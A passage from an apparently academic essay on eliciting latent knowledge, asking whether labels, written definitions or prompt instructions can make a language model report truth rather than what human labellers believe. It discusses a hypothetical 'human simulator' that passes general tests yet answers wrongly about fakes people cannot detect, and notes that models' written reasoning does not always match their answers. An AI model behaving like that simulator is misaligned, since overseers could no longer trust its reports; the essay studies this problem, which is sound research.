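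The method would be least useful for the vault. Suppose one head became a direct translator and another a human simulator. They would disagree about exactly the videos that fool people, and the person asked to choose between them would choose the simulator. Checking the answer in another way, for example by opening the vault, would help, but then the question would no longer be about something hidden from the labellers.

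### Written definitions and instructions

Developers can also put the intended concept into words, and some train language models on documents that describe how the model should behave. A developer could write, "A statement is true if things are as it says, even if everyone believes otherwise." For any reader who understands it, this sentence rules out "what the labellers believe" as the meaning of "true". No number of honest labels could rule that out, because honest labels always match what the labellers believe.

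Poulis and colleagues' experiments provide some indirect evidence about written additions. They added an instruction to the prompt, such as the question "Is the following correct?", and trained probes on the resulting activations. Without an instruction, probes trained on two-step sums transferred weakly to facts about cities. With instructions, they scored 0.96, and probes trained on one-step sums rose from 0.96 to 1.0. But the activations for three-step sums remained hard to separate. With one of the instructions, even a probe trained on such sums scored only 0.59. The models had about 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the instructions didn't change their weights, so the results don't show what training on a definition would do.

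The earlier experiments on definitions also give reason for caution, since models could define a concept correctly and still misapply it. The definition of "true" relies on the words "things are as it says". If a model has learned to treat every such phrase as meaning "people would conclude that things are so", giving it the definition will not correct the mistake. Wittgenstein made the same point about explaining "two" to someone who doesn't yet understand "number".

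Asking the model about the difference wouldn't settle this. A human simulator would answer that everyone can be wrong, that believing something doesn't make it true, and that a convincing fake isn't a diamond, because people say these things. It could pass any test of the general inferences that Brandom associates with "true", and would give a wrong answer only about a particular fake that people couldn't detect.

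A written definition helps most when a model has already learned the intended concept and the definition only has to identify it. This may be common. A model trained on a lot of text has probably learned to distinguish truth from popular belief in many ordinary cases, but labels alone may not make clear which one its developers want.

### When human concepts give out

One objection is that this holds machines to a standard that people don't meet. Our concepts also come from limited experience and don't always settle what to say about a new case. For example, if a thief grinds the diamond to dust and leaves the dust on the pedestal, our concepts may not settle whether the diamond is still in the room. If there is no correct answer, a system that answers "yes" hasn't made a mistake.

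People also take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues point to related problems in education and comparative psychology, and suggest that all learning systems may have them. For example, a student who memorises past exam papers can pass without understanding the subject. We don't conclude from this that the student represents nothing about the world. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise reject the argument that if language models rely on shortcuts, they don't represent the world.

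The objection is right that a concept needn't settle every case, but most of the failures in this section are clear cases, unlike the diamond dust. An untreated patient's lung has plainly collapsed, and a diamond that a thief has carried off is plainly not in the room. Christiano and colleagues set border cases aside, and the problem they describe still arises without them.

Unlike an ordinary classifier, people can also notice that a case is unusual, look for reasons for and against applying a word to it, and change how they use the word. When astronomers reclassified Pluto, they argued about what should count as a planet. People can even use reasoning to apply a word to things nobody has observed. Friedl and colleagues recall that astronomers worked out Neptune's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, before Johann Galle found it with a telescope in 1846. Pictures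 labelled "planet" would not have been enough to work out where it was.

DivDis can flag pictures that the training labels didn't settle, such as one of a cow in a desert, because its heads disagree about them. But it doesn't produce reasons for either answer, and a person has to choose between them. A language model can write out reasons for calling something a planet, although the steps a model writes don't always lead to the answer it gives, as Qwen3-32B's sums showed. People's stated reasons aren't always their real ones either. A more informative test would be to give a model a good reason to change its answer about one unfamiliar case, then check whether it also changes its answers about other cases to which the same reason applies.
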